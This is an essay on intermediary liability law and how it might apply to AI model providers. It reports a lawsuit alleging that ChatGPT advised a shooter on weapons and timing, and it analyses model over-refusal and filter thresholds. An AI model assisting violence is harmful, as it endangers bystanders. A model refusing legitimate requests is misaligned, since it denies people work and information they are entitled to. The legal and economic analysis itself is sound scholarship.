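# Lessons from intermediary liability laws for assigning liability to AI model providers

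## The three laws and the AI supply chain

Intermediaries are online services, such as hosts, search engines and marketplaces, that carry or store what other people say or do. Intermediary liability is their legal responsibility for the wrongs of their users. Since the 1990s, lawmakers in the United States and Europe have written rules on when a victim may sue the service as well as the user. Section 230 of the US Communications Act, passed in 1996, gave services broad protection, and the FOSTA-SESTA statute removed part of that protection in 2018. In the European Union, the e-Commerce Directive of 2000 protected hosts only if they acted once they knew of illegal content. The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 now contains the same rules.

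Companies that develop AI models face a similar problem. People sometimes use a released model to commit wrongs, which lawyers and policy writers call downstream misuse. Few courts have decided whether the developer should be liable for it. The older laws provide about thirty years of experience with how companies behave under different liability rules.

### A shooting and a lawsuit

In April 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. On May 10, 2026, Vandana Joshi, the widow of victim Tiru Chabba, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in federal court. Prosecutors believe ChatGPT advised the accused man, Phoenix Ikner, on his choice of weapon and ammunition, on whether a gun would work well close up, and on the place and time that would put the most people in danger (Martin 2026, *Lawsuit blames ChatGPT maker OpenAI for bot helping plan a mass shooting*).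 Ikner has pleaded not guilty. Florida's attorney general has opened a separate criminal investigation into ChatGPT.

OpenAI denies wrongdoing. Its spokesperson told Martin that ChatGPT gave factual answers available from public sources online and did not encourage anything illegal. The company has also asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). One victim's widow has responded that the First Amendment's protection of free speech does not cover OpenAI's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

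Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. A plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, and a company that could not foresee a crime will argue that it owed none. Under strict liability, the company would be liable whether or not it had taken reasonable care, and much of that defence would no longer apply.

The Florida suit is one of many. By early September 2026, OpenAI faced more than fifty consumer harm and wrongful death suits, including thirty new ones over its alleged role in a school massacre in Tumbler Ridge, Canada (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*).

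### Publisher or distributor: US law before 1996

American judges first dealt with intermediary liability in libel cases, where they used categories from print. A publisher, such as a newspaper, is liable for a libel it prints almost as if it had written the words. A distributor, such as a bookshop, newsstand or library, isn't expected to read everything it carries, so it is liable only if it knew or had reason to know that the material was defamatory.

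In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court in New York treated an online service as a distributor. CompuServe gave its subscribers access to *Rumorville*, a newsletter about the news business that an outside firm wrote and uploaded. A competitor of the newsletter sued CompuServe over statements in it. CompuServe had no opportunity to review the newsletter before it appeared, and the court compared the service to an electronic library. CompuServe won because the plaintiffs could not show that it knew or should have known about the statements.

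Four years later Prodigy lost on almost the same question. Prodigy marketed itself as a family service, published content guidelines, ran software that screened for offensive words, and appointed board leaders who could delete posts. In October 1994 an anonymous user of its financial bulletin board accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud in a share offering, and the firm sued. The New York trial court in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995) held that Prodigy's efforts to control content made it a publisher, which meant it could be liable for any of the roughly 60,000 messages its users posted each day.

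Together, the two rulings penalized services for moderating. A service that deleted most of the abuse on its boards became liable for whatever it missed, while one that reviewed nothing was safe until someone could prove it knew about the abuse. A cautious company could either give up moderating or moderate so heavily that nothing risky remained. Congress wanted neither outcome from an industry it hoped would keep pornography away from children.

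### Section 230

Congress responded to the Prodigy problem within a year by passing Section 230. The section's title in the U.S. Code, *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, reflects that origin. Two of its provisions are the most important.

Subsection (c)(1) concerns material that a service leaves up. Courts may not treat a provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". An interactive computer service is, roughly, any service, system or software provider that gives many users access to a server. This includes websites, apps and internet access companies. An information content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A company can be both, so a newspaper's website is protected for its readers' comments but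 not for its own articles.

In practice, a claim fails if the defendant runs such a service, the claim would treat it as a publisher or speaker, and the content came from somebody else. The text does not mention distributors, and a plaintiff soon argued that a service that ignored complaints should still be liable as a distributor. The federal appeals court in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997) rejected the argument because it considered distributor liability a kind of publisher liability, and other courts followed. That reading turned (c)(1) into an immunity, a rule that bars a claim whatever the defendant knew or did, so a US website can read a complaint about a defamatory post, do nothing, and still have the suit dismissed.

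Under subsection (c)(2), a provider is not liable for voluntary, good-faith steps to restrict material it considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material. A second clause protects companies that give others the technical means to block content, such as makers of filtering software. Together, the two subsections override *Stratton Oakmont*, so a service may moderate heavily, lightly or badly without becoming liable for the material it leaves up.

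Section 230 has exceptions that matter for applying it to AI. It has no effect on federal criminal law, so it never prevents federal prosecutors from charging a website. It also does not affect communications privacy law or intellectual property law, and copyright has had its own regime since 1998. State law applies only where it is consistent with Section 230. The immunity has its main effect here, because most claims for personal injury, defamation and negligence in the United States arise under state law, as a claim like Joshi's normally would. Whether the immunity covers text that a model itself composes is disputed, and the answer depends largely on the meaning of the words "another" and "in whole or in part".

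### FOSTA-SESTA

Congress left the core of this arrangement intact for two decades. The *Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act of 2017* (2018) then made an exception for sex trafficking and prostitution. The act is known as FOSTA-SESTA because it includes provisions from a Senate bill, the Stop Enabling Sex Traffickers Act. In the preamble, Congress accused websites that promote prostitution of being "reckless in allowing the sale of sex trafficking victims".

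The statute created a federal crime, section 2421A of title 18 of the US Code. It applies to anyone who owns, manages or operates an interactive computer service with the intent to promote or facilitate the prostitution of another person. The maximum sentence is ten years, or twenty-five if the defendant promotes or facilitates the prostitution of five or more people or acts in reckless disregard of the fact that the conduct contributed to sex trafficking. Anyone injured by either of these aggravated offences can sue for damages. Proving that prostitution is legal in the place the service targeted is a defence to the basic charge and to the aggravated charge involving five or more people. Congress did not define "promote" or "facilitate".

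A second change was to section 1591, the existing trafficking crime, which punishes traffickers and those who benefit from "participation in a venture" that engages in trafficking. FOSTA-SESTA defined that phrase as "knowingly assisting, supporting, or facilitating" a trafficking violation. The definition combines a mental requirement (knowingly) with a loose description of the act (supporting, facilitating), and a website's lawyers have to work out how it applies to a classified ad or a chat room.

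Then came the amendment to Section 230 itself. It reopened these claims:

- civil suits by trafficking victims under section 1595 of title 18, if the underlying conduct violates section 1591;
- state criminal charges for conduct that would violate section 1591;
- state criminal charges for conduct that would violate section 2421A, where prostitution is illegal in the targeted jurisdiction.

Congress applied the amendment to conduct before and after its passage. It also let state attorneys general bring civil suits on behalf of their residents against violators of section 1591. The amendment left the protection in (c)(2)(A) unchanged, so a service still cannot be held liable for removing material in good faith.

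FOSTA narrowed Section 230 immunity less than its reputation suggests. *FOSTA in a Legal Context*, by Hacking//Hustling, a collective that works on technology and sex workers' rights, lists the same three exceptions and notes that press reports wrongly credited the statute with enabling several state-law civil suits. Federal prosecutors did not need the amendment, because Section 230 had never barred federal criminal charges. FOSTA also created a right to damages under section 2421A but did not include it in the list of claims that Section 230 no longer blocks, so a defendant can argue that immunity still applies. The condition on victims' suits has also turned out to be strict. Section 1595 on its own covers those who benefit from a venture they should have known was trafficking, which is a negligence-like standard. But the federal appeals court in *Does v. Reddit* (2022) held that a website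 loses its immunity only if its own conduct violates section 1591, which for a website means knowing participation.

Albert, Brundige and Lee similarly find, in a law review article on the statute, that on a strict reading the changes to Section 230 make little difference in most circumstances, while the new criminal provisions could cover vast amounts of speech and advocacy. That possible breadth helps explain what websites did next, because a company's lawyers respond to the worst plausible reading of a criminal statute, especially when the possible sentence is twenty-five years in prison.

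### The e-Commerce Directive and the Digital Services Act

European lawmakers chose a middle course from the start. The e-Commerce Directive required EU member states to exempt intermediaries from liability in their national law under certain conditions. Articles 12 to 15 (full text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database) set out those conditions and sort services by function.

Article 12 protects a "mere conduit", such as an internet access company, from liability for what it transmits, provided that it does not start the transmission, choose the receiver, or select or modify the information. Article 13 also protects caching, the temporary storage of copies to speed up delivery. The service must leave the information unmodified, follow the usual technical rules, and promptly remove its copy once it actually knows that the original has gone or that an authority has ordered its removal.

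Article 14, which matters most for social media and marketplaces, covers hosting. A host is not liable for what a user stores if it has no actual knowledge of illegal activity or information. For damages claims, the host must also be unaware of facts or circumstances that make the illegality apparent. Once it has such knowledge or awareness, it keeps its protection only if it acts "expeditiously" to remove the material or disable access to it. The protection does not apply if the user acts under the host's authority or control.

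The Directive's rule for hosts is a safe harbor, a protection that holds only while the company meets stated conditions. It resembles the distributor rule of *Cubby*, and it gives complaints a legal force that they lack under Section 230, because a complaint can give the host the knowledge that requires it to act promptly or lose protection. In this procedure, called notice and takedown, someone notifies the host, which then removes the content or risks being held liable in court. The Directive left the details to member states, but the DSA has since added common procedures for complaints and appeals. A host that loses the safe harbor is liable only if national law, such as defamation or copyright law, makes it so.

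Article 15 forbids states to impose a general duty on services to monitor everything users transmit or store, or to search for signs of illegality. Without this rule, a state might order hosts to look for illegal material and so gain the knowledge that can make them liable. Courts can still order a service to end or prevent a particular infringement, and states can require services to report alleged illegal activity to the authorities.

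The DSA is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state without national legislation. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, part of a law firm's online edition of the DSA, shows that the DSA deletes Articles 12 to 15 of the Directive and redirects references to them to its own Articles 4, 5, 6 and 8. The final text from the Council of the European Union (2022) confirms that the wording barely changes, though there are two important additions. Article 6 withholds the hosting exemption from some online marketplaces under consumer protection law, where an average consumer would believe that the marketplace, or a seller under its control, supplied the product. Under Article 7, a service does not lose its exemption solely because it voluntarily investigates illegal content in good faith and with diligence. This is a modest answer to the Prodigy problem and weaker than the American one,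 because a host that finds something illegal in its own investigation then knows about it and has to act.

| Rule | Protected party | Protection from | Condition | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 230(c)(1) | Providers and users of interactive computer services | Claims that treat them as publisher or speaker | The content comes from someone else | A part in creating or developing the content; a claim in an excepted field |
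| Section 230(c)(2)(A) | The same | Claims over restricting material | Voluntary action in good faith | Bad faith |
| Section 230 after FOSTA-SESTA | The same | As above, minus certain trafficking and prostitution claims | No new condition | Conduct that violates section 1591 or, in state prosecutions, section 2421A |
| Directive Arts. 12–13, now DSA Arts. 4–5 | Conduits and caches | Liability for information they transmit or briefly store | A passive technical role | Altering the information; for caches, keeping a copy after learning that the original is gone |
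| Directive Art. 14, now DSA Art. 6 | Hosts | Liability for information users store | No knowledge of illegality, or prompt removal | Knowledge without prompt action; control over the user |

Under *Stratton Oakmont*, a forum with moderators was liable for a defamatory post from the moment it appeared. Under Section 230, the forum is never liable for the post, even after repeated complaints. The European rule protects the forum until a complaint or its own staff make the illegality apparent, and after that it keeps that protection only if it acts quickly.

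### Developer, deployer, user, victim

All three laws are based on an arrangement in which one user supplies content, a service carries it, and a third person is harmed. AI adds another party to the supply chain, and the content goes from the service to the user.

The AI supply chain starts with the model provider, the company that develops a model and offers it through an app, an interface for programmers, or downloadable weights (the trained model's numerical parameters). Another business, the deployer, may then build the model into its own product, such as a bank's customer service bot or a start-up's companion app. The user comes next, followed by the victim, who may never have used the product. In the Florida case, OpenAI both developed the model and operates the app, so there is no separate deployer. When there is one, it knows its customers and writes the standing instructions under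 which the model works, while the provider knows the model but often doesn't know who is using it.

Another difference is that a user's post on a bulletin board reaches the public and does harm directly, while a chatbot's answer goes to the user and usually does harm only if the user acts on it. The answers to the gunman's questions, for example, injured nobody until someone acted on them. Some misuse is closer to the bulletin board case, as when a user has a model write a libel or produce an illegal image and then publishes it. Lessons from platform law apply fairly directly to that kind of misuse, but applying them takes more care when the complaint is that a model gave a dangerous person useful information.

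How much the provider can do about any of this depends on how it releases the model. A hosted model runs on computers the provider controls. The provider can train it to decline certain requests, run automatic filters over each prompt and answer, keep records, suspend accounts, and change or withdraw the model for everyone overnight. Some of these measures amount to checking everything users do, which EU law forbids states to require of hosts. They also recreate the problem Prodigy had, because a provider whose safety staff review flagged conversations will eventually have seen something it failed to stop, and a plaintiff will seek the records of that review.

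A provider that releases downloadable weights loses nearly all control over the model once it is downloaded. Before release, the provider can choose the training data, train the model to refuse, test it, attach a licence, or decide not to release it. Afterwards, it sees no prompts and cannot suspend anyone. Users can retrain the model to remove its refusals, and nobody can recall the copies. A rule modelled on Article 14, under which liability begins when the company knows and fails to act, would therefore work very differently for hosted and open-weight models. The provider of a hosted model can cut off a user once it learns of misuse, but the provider of open weights cannot act on that knowledge, so liability could meaningfully influence only its earlier decision to publish.

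### What critics of liability fear

If no law makes providers pay damages, people in Joshi's position bear the loss, and providers have less reason to prevent similar harm. The case against liability starts from OpenAI's defence. Hunters and sport shooters ask which ammunition suits which gun, and students ask when a campus building is busy. If a provider must pay when the rare questioner turns out to be a killer, it may stop answering such questions for everyone.

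Platforms over-remove when they delete lawful content. Models make the corresponding error, over-refusal, when they refuse legitimate requests that are safe to answer. Collateral censorship is a narrower term for a private company's suppression of lawful speech because it fears liability for what others say. A model may also over-refuse because of clumsy training or its developer's worry about bad press, so a high refusal rate does not show that liability caused the refusals. Showing that liability is the cause requires evidence that refusals change as legal risk changes.

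The objections to provider liability depend on three questions of fact. Would providers liable for misuse refuse too many legitimate requests? Would they suppress lawful speech, including speech that users write with a model's help and information that users have a right to receive? Would the losses fall mainly on marginalized users, such as sex workers looking for safety advice or teenagers with questions about their sexuality, because filters mistake their ordinary questions for prohibited ones?

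## Why a company liable for its users' acts blocks too much

In *Smith v. California* (1959), the US Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that made booksellers liable for obscene books even if they didn't know what the books contained. The Court reasoned that booksellers would then stock only books they had inspected, so customers would lose lawful books along with obscene ones. According to *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity* (Wu, 2011), the distributor rule that later protected CompuServe grew out of this concern.

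Meyerson's *Authors, Editors, and Uncommon Carriers* (1995) argues that a distributor would be more timid than an author because it has "no powerful political belief or pride of authorship" to set against the cost of a lawsuit. Jack Balkin, a constitutional scholar, discussed the problem in a 1999 article on free speech and hostile environments, which Wu draws on for his account of collateral censorship. Balkin returned to the subject in *Old School/New School Speech Regulation* (2014), which contrasts penalties and injunctions against individual speakers with newer controls that work through the digital infrastructure people use to communicate.

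### The carrier's small stake

Kreimer (2006) explained in *Censorship by Proxy* that one more customer brings an internet company very little revenue, while a single penalty can be many times larger. Dropping a troublesome website almost always costs less than hiring a lawyer to defend it. Even when the expected penalty is no larger than the expected revenue, a company that dislikes risk will drop the customer.

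Kreimer gives an example from Pennsylvania, where officials asked internet access companies to block about 400 web addresses that they said contained child pornography. In all but one instance the companies complied without a court order, and they also blocked around 1.2 million innocent websites. They had little reason to look for a more precise method, because they mostly had no relationship with the owners of those sites. When one company insisted on a court order, the state's attorney general issued a press release that effectively accused it of aiding paedophiles.

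The Pennsylvania case involved official demands under a criminal law, and some of the damage came from crude blocking technology. A model provider can refuse one request without refusing related ones, so it should cause less of that damage. But training a model to be more cautious about a topic may change its answers to many harmless questions on that topic.

Wu adds that intermediaries deserve special treatment because they suppress more speech than the authors themselves would. Fear of liability alone is not enough reason, since authors also keep quiet when they might be sued, and if they keep too quiet, lawmakers should change the rule for everyone. Someone who posts a warning about a dishonest employer may want revenge or recognition, or may feel a duty to help others. The website gets none of these rewards, and its advertising revenue hardly changes if one post disappears. The author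 also knows what happened and may have documents to prove it, while the website's staff must judge many posts quickly and without the facts. Wu worries most about true allegations of corporate wrongdoing, which are among the most useful posts on a financial message board but also among the riskiest for its operator.

### A threshold for refusing

The same reasoning applies to a model provider deciding whether its chatbot should answer a request. Suppose the answer earns the provider *b* and gives everyone else, mainly the user, a benefit worth *v*. With probability *p*, the answer leads to a harm of size *H*. The provider then expects to pay *L* in damages, settlements and legal fees, weighted by the chance that it will have to pay them.

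The provider's expected gain from answering is *b* − *pL*, so it refuses when

*p* > *b*/*L*.

Society's expected gain is *b* + *v* − *pH*, so a refusal is worthwhile only when

*p* > (*b* + *v*)/*H*.

The provider blocks too much if it starts refusing at a lower risk than society would want, which happens when

*L*/*H* > *b*/(*b* + *v*).

In words, a provider over-blocks when its share of the harm is larger than its share of the benefit.

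Suppose a provider earns 1 cent from an answer, others gain 9 cents, and the answer could cause $10,000 of harm, which the provider would have to pay in full. The provider will refuse any request with a risk of harm above 1 in 1,000,000, even though answering is a net benefit to society until the risk reaches 1 in 100,000.

A request with a risk of 1 in 200,000 falls between the two thresholds. If the provider answered a million such requests, the answers would be worth $100,000 in total and cause about five harms, which would cost $50,000. Society would be better off by $50,000. But the provider would earn $10,000 and pay $50,000, so it refuses all of them.

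Wu's comparison with authors fits this arithmetic. Suppose that 5 of the 9 cents go to the user. A user who faced the full $10,000 would accept a risk of at most 1 in 200,000. That is too cautious for society, but it is still five times the risk the provider would accept. The Supreme Court has already made some allowance for timid speakers in US defamation law. Public officials and public figures, for example, can win only if the speaker knew that a statement was false or was reckless about its truth. An intermediary whose stake is smaller than the speaker's needs more protection to behave as the speaker would.

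Reducing *L* to $1,000 solves the problem in this example. The provider then refuses requests when the risk of harm exceeds 1 in 100,000 (1 cent divided by $1,000), as society would. The two thresholds match because the provider pays a tenth of the harm and receives a tenth of the benefit. If *L* is zero, the provider has no financial reason to refuse anything, however dangerous, and the victims bear the whole loss. If *L* is between zero and $1,000, the provider still answers some requests it should refuse. At $100, for instance, it tolerates a risk of 1 in 10,000.

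No single discount suits every request. If others gain 99 cents from an answer about the symptoms of an overdose, for example, the provider's share of the benefit falls to 1 percent, and the right payment falls to $100. If only the provider gains, it should pay for the harm in full. A court or legislature cannot set a separate payment for each kind of question, so a uniform rule will tend to suppress the answers that are most valuable to people other than the provider. The payment that gives the provider the right incentive may also be too small to compensate the victim, who could lose $10,000 and receive only $1,000 from the provider.

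Two of the quantities are hard to measure. One is the risk *p*, which should include only the danger that the answer adds. OpenAI argued in the Florida case that the facts it gave were available from public sources, which amounts to claiming that the answer added almost no danger. If courts make a provider pay whenever a criminal has used its product, even when he would have succeeded without it, they charge it for more harm than it caused and give it another reason to refuse requests.

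The size of the harm is also uncertain. *Disinformation, Stochastic Harm, and Costly Effort* (2021) analyses a platform that spends money to reduce the chance of a harmful event, and finds that a strictly liable platform makes the right effort only if its fine equals the full cost of the harm to society. This result differs from the threshold calculation because extra effort costs the platform only money and doesn't deprive anyone of a useful answer. The paper nonetheless expresses doubt that strict liability would work for disinformation, because the link between a platform and a later harm is loose and nobody can reliably estimate the damage in advance.

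For very large harms the calculation gives the opposite result, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. If a misused model caused $100 billion of damage and its provider had $5 billion, the provider would pay at most 5 percent of the harm even under full liability. That is less than the 10 percent share of the benefit assumed above, so the provider would refuse too little.

### Imperfect filters

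So far we have assumed that the provider knows the risk of each request. In practice it has to rely on a filter, such as a classifier that scores how dangerous each request is, and the filter makes mistakes. A stricter setting catches more dangerous requests but also refuses more harmless ones.

Suppose a provider receives a million requests, ten of which will lead to harm if it answers them. The values are the same as before, and running the filter costs nothing. On a lenient setting, the filter refuses 10,000 requests, including nine of the ten dangerous ones. On a strict setting, it refuses 300,000, including all ten.

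| Setting | Requests refused | Harms that occur | Net value to society | Provider's profit if *L* = $10,000 | Provider's profit if *L* = $1,000 | Provider's profit if *L* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 10 | $0 | −$90,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Lenient | 10,000 | 1 | $89,000 | −$100 | $8,900 | $9,900 |
| Strict | 300,000 | 0 | $70,000 | $7,000 | $7,000 | $7,000 |

Society does best with the lenient filter. A fully liable provider chooses the strict one, which refuses another 290,000 requests to prevent one more harm. Those refusals cost society $29,000 in lost answers and save it $10,000, but the provider loses only $2,900 in revenue and avoids a $10,000 payment. At *L* = $1,000 it chooses the lenient filter, and with no liability it uses no filter at all.

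A better filter would shrink the problem. If engineers could catch the tenth dangerous request while refusing only 20,000 harmless ones, using that setting would be better for both society and the fully liable provider. Liability also gives the provider a reason to pay for such improvements, so it could increase refusals less in the long run than it does at first. An immune provider's only financial reasons to build a filter are to please its customers or protect its reputation.

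### Economic models of platform liability

*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) models a richer version of the problem, in which a platform sets prices and spends money on finding harmful firms. The platform connects firms with users. Users join for free, and firms pay a price for each interaction, as advertisers do on a social network. Some firms are safe and others are harmful. The harmful ones gain more from each interaction than the safe ones, but they impose losses on users that exceed those gains. The platform can identify harmful firms only by paying for audits, and a bigger audit effort catches a larger share of them.

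Hua and Spier find that the platform need not be held liable if the firms can pay for all the harm they cause, because full liability deters the harmful firms on its own. The case for platform liability arises when wrongdoers are judgment-proof, meaning they have too little money to pay damages. A liable platform will then raise its price, which drives away harmful firms if they are less willing to pay than safe ones. If they are more willing to pay, the higher price does not deter them, and the platform spends more on detecting and blocking them.

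This is a serious argument for holding model providers liable, because many people who misuse models, such as mass shooters, will be unable to compensate their victims. Hua and Spier note that their analysis would be the same if the victims were bystanders instead of the platform's users. A higher price would probably do little to stop a determined attacker, so most of the benefit would have to come from detection.

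Hua and Spier also find that the best level of liability may be lower than the harm that the wrongdoers leave unpaid. When the platform blocks a firm, the platform loses only the price the firm would have paid, but the firm also loses its profit. Under full liability, the platform therefore overestimates the net benefit of catching another harmful firm and may spend too much on audits, just as the provider ignored *v* in the threshold calculation. However, their main model assumes that audits never block a safe firm by mistake, and such mistakes are what most worries critics of provider liability. Hua and Spier address these false positives in an extension.

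They reach a more cautious conclusion about online shops, where buyers choose whether to deal with a seller. If buyers can see how carefully the shop checks its sellers, and if they bear all of the harm themselves, they will pay less at a careless shop. Liability is then unnecessary and may make things worse. It is useful if buyers cannot see the checking or if other people suffer some of the harm. An AI user who receives bad medical advice is in some ways like the buyer, although few users can see how a provider tests its models. The victims of a shooting are unlike the buyer because they did not choose to deal with the provider.

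*Platform Liability and Innovation* (Jeon, Lefouili and Madio) studies marketplaces where imitators infringe innovators' intellectual property. A liable marketplace removes more infringing products, but it also raises or lowers the commission it charges sellers. Liability can therefore encourage or discourage innovation, depending on how strongly buyers and sellers attract each other. If innovation falls, everyone in the market is worse off, including the innovators the rule was meant to protect. This result depends on innovators selling through the marketplace themselves, and most victims of a misused AI model have no such relationship with its provider.

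Other studies of strict platform liability have mixed results. Hua and Spier discuss a 2022 model by Yasui in which sellers invest in safety to build a reputation. Strict platform liability weakens that incentive, because buyers who expect compensation care less about whether a product is safe. Hua and Spier also describe work by De Chiara and colleagues, who find that strict liability can be desirable when a hosting platform filters out copyright infringements and the copyright owners do not use the platform. Those owners are closer to the position of a bystander harmed by AI, but the analysis leaves out prices.

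None of these papers models a chatbot that refuses requests. They show that a platform with no liability often does too little to stop judgment-proof wrongdoers, and Hua and Spier show that making it pay for all the remaining harm can lead it to audit too much. Measured rates of over-removal by platforms and over-refusal by AI models are more direct evidence than these theories of how far a particular provider's refusals exceed the right level.

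### Customers who pay or leave

The argument for over-blocking is weaker if a company captures more of the value of its answers. According to Wu and Kreimer, the legal scholar Assaf Hamdani argued in 2002 that strict liability would make internet providers censor too much because they do not receive the full value of the conduct they police. But he also examined how markets could align the interests of providers and subscribers. Wu cites Hamdani's work on auction sites, which lose a fee whenever they block a listing and so have a stronger reason to be careful about what they block.

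Doug Lichtman and Eric Posner, who argued for making internet providers liable, put more faith in markets. They expected customers to leave any provider that blocked too much. A provider could also charge risky customers more instead of cutting them off, and a subsidy could make up for benefits that customers could not pay for. The subsidy would work in the example above if the government paid the provider 9 cents per answer and held it fully liable, because the provider would then weigh 10 cents against the whole harm, just as society does. Kreimer thought it fanciful to expect any government to adopt such a precisely balanced subsidy.

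Kreimer also had practical objections to the rest of the argument. Many people cannot choose their provider, because they go online at work, college or a library. Others never learn that anything is missing. A Google image search for "sex" in June 2005 returned 1.7 million results without a filter and 1.12 million with the default one, and users could discover the filter only by opening a preferences page. If a company charged customers by risk, it would have to base its prices on averages, so the careful owner of a dissident website would pay for the recklessness of others in the same category. Kreimer expected gay liberation sites to pay more than sites about colonial American recipes, because more of them would come close to the legal line on obscenity.

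The gap is smaller for AI providers than for the internet companies of 2006. Many of their users pay a monthly subscription, and businesses using a model through a programming interface typically pay by the amount of text they process, so each refusal costs the provider some revenue. Users also notice a chatbot's refusal much more easily than a missing search result, although they may not notice when an answer leaves something out. If a provider captures 5 of the 10 cents that an answer is worth, it will accept a risk of up to 1 in 200,000 under full liability. That threshold is half of society's instead of a tenth, so the provider still refuses too much.

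Competition could even close the gap. Suppose a subscriber is worth $200 to the provider over time, and one unnecessary refusal increases the chance that the subscriber cancels by 1 in 1,000. The refusal then costs the provider 20 cents, which is more than the social value of the answer. The provider would tolerate a risk of 1 in 50,000 and answer too much. Most of the revenue it would lose by refusing would go to a rival, so society would lose very little.

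The threat of losing customers discourages a provider from refusing too much only if a rival would have answered. When one company is unusually cautious, its customers can go elsewhere, but a new liability law makes all the providers it covers more cautious at once. Dissatisfied users then have fewer alternatives, unless they turn to a provider outside the law's reach or run an open-weight model themselves. Providers have even less reason to risk liability for free users, or for subscribers who rarely hit a refusal and would not cancel over one. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) argues that reforms meant to align the interests of social media and search companies with those of their users, including changes to liability shields, would also work for generative AI. But it warns that companies facing rigorous enforcement may restrict too much content to avoid liability.

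### Carrier or speaker

A more basic objection is that collateral censorship concerns other people's speech, while a chatbot's answer comes from the company's own product. Wu's approach is useful here because he distinguishes speakers from intermediaries by their incentives and social role, and gives less weight to who created the content. He compares two people who each passed on an email written by someone else. Ilena Rosenthal posted hers to online newsgroups as part of a debate she had joined, and she had time to check it, so Wu considers her a speaker. Tom Cremers ran a mailing list and forwarded messages from its members. He gained little from any single message and had many to review, which made him an intermediary.

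Wu applies the same test to Accusearch, a company that sold telephone records. Outside researchers obtained the records, but he treats Accusearch as a speaker because customers placed their orders with it and the records appeared to come from it.

A model provider resembles both Accusearch and Cremers in some ways. It looks like a speaker because its users see the answer as the product's own, no other person wrote it, and good answers improve the company's reputation. But like an intermediary, it handles more requests than its staff could review, has seconds to respond, and gains very little from any one answer. It often doesn't know why the user is asking, which can matter more to the risk than anything else. The provider is even closer to an intermediary when a user supplies a defamatory story and asks only for better grammar.

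Calling the provider a speaker does not change *b*, *v* or *L*, so the provider will refuse as often as before, but it does change the remedy. Wu argues that an overcautious speaker is censoring itself, and that lawmakers should respond by changing the underlying liability rule, for example by requiring proof of fault, instead of granting immunity. He also argues that collateral censorship does not justify immunity when a duty applies specifically to the intermediary, such as an internet provider's promise to scan its customers' email for viruses. A duty to test a model before release would be of this kind, though it could still cause over-refusal if the penalty were far out of proportion to the provider's share of the benefit.

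Wu accepts that some collateral censorship may be tolerable. In obscenity cases, the Supreme Court has allowed distributors to be held liable if they knew the general nature of the material, even if they didn't know it was legally obscene. Cautious distributors will therefore drop some lawful pornography, and the Court has seemed less troubled by that loss than by the loss of true criticism. A legislature could similarly accept some mistaken refusals of requests that come close to asking how to make a biological weapon, since *H* is enormous and few people need the answer. It would have much less reason to accept the same rate of mistaken refusals for questions about contraception.

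## Whether the legal shields cover what a model writes

In both the United States and the EU, whether a company sued over a chatbot's answer gets the protection that a forum has for its users' posts depends mainly on who supplied the words. In August 2026, the law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *The Pipe, Not the Posts* that courts had yet to address Section 230's application to new generative AI features.

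### The material contribution test

A court applying Section 230(c)(1) asks who created or developed the particular statement that the plaintiff calls unlawful. If the defendant created or developed it even in part, the statement did not come only from "another" content provider, so the defendant loses its immunity for that statement but keeps it for everything else on the site.

Read literally, "in part" would leave little of the immunity, because every website arranges and displays what its users write. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, narrowed the phrase in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). The site, which matched people looking for flatmates, made users state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and housing groups sued it for discrimination. Under the court's test, a site counts as a developer if it "contributes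 materially" to the content's alleged illegality (Tushnet's blog, 2026, discussing a recent AI case). Roommates.com lost its immunity for the compulsory questions but kept it for a box where users could write whatever they liked.

The court also said that a website stays immune if it corrects a user's spelling or trims a long post. It would lose that immunity if it deleted the word "not" from a message saying that somebody did not steal a painting, because the edit would create the libel.

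These examples carry over to chatbots fairly well. If a user pastes in a false accusation and asks for better grammar, the provider has a good argument that the libel came from the user. It has almost no such argument if a user asks what a law professor is known for and the model invents a crime. The hard cases are in between, such as when a user asks for an article accusing a neighbour of theft and the model adds a date, a witness and a quotation.

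### Four ways to build a system

Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, applied the test to four designs. The simplest is a base model, trained only to continue text in the style of its training data. Henderson and his coauthors think it would usually have no immunity because it composes new sentences. They think it might have some when it repeats its training data word for word or reuses material from the user's prompt.

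An extractive system, which answers only with quotations, has the best chance of immunity because it works much like a search engine. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a federal appeals court protected Google from liability for an automatically generated search snippet that placed Colin O'Kroley's name beside words about a child indecency case unrelated to him. But Henderson and colleagues doubt that every quotation would be immune. They describe a system that was asked what to do during a seizure and answered with a medical website's list of things not to do. A court might well find that the system, not the website, made the advice dangerous.

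A retrieval-augmented system, such as Google's AI Overviews, looks up documents and writes an answer based on them. A faithful paraphrase is similar to a search snippet. However, the system can also add a claim that appears in none of the documents, and the links beside that claim may make it more convincing. Henderson and colleagues expect courts to face a complicated inquiry into how much of the text came from the sources and how much from the model.

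The last design is a model trained on human feedback. Companies hire contractors to write good answers and rate the model's attempts, then train the model to give answers more like the ones the contractors prefer. This makes the company look more like a publisher producing its own material. Ratings that ordinary users give without the company's direction might still count as third-party content, but relying on them is risky. Microsoft let the public shape its chatbot Tay in 2016, and users soon had it producing racist messages.

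The assistants most people now use combine several of these designs. Developers train a base model on human feedback and often let it search the web. A single answer might therefore contain a protected quotation followed by an unprotected comment on it.

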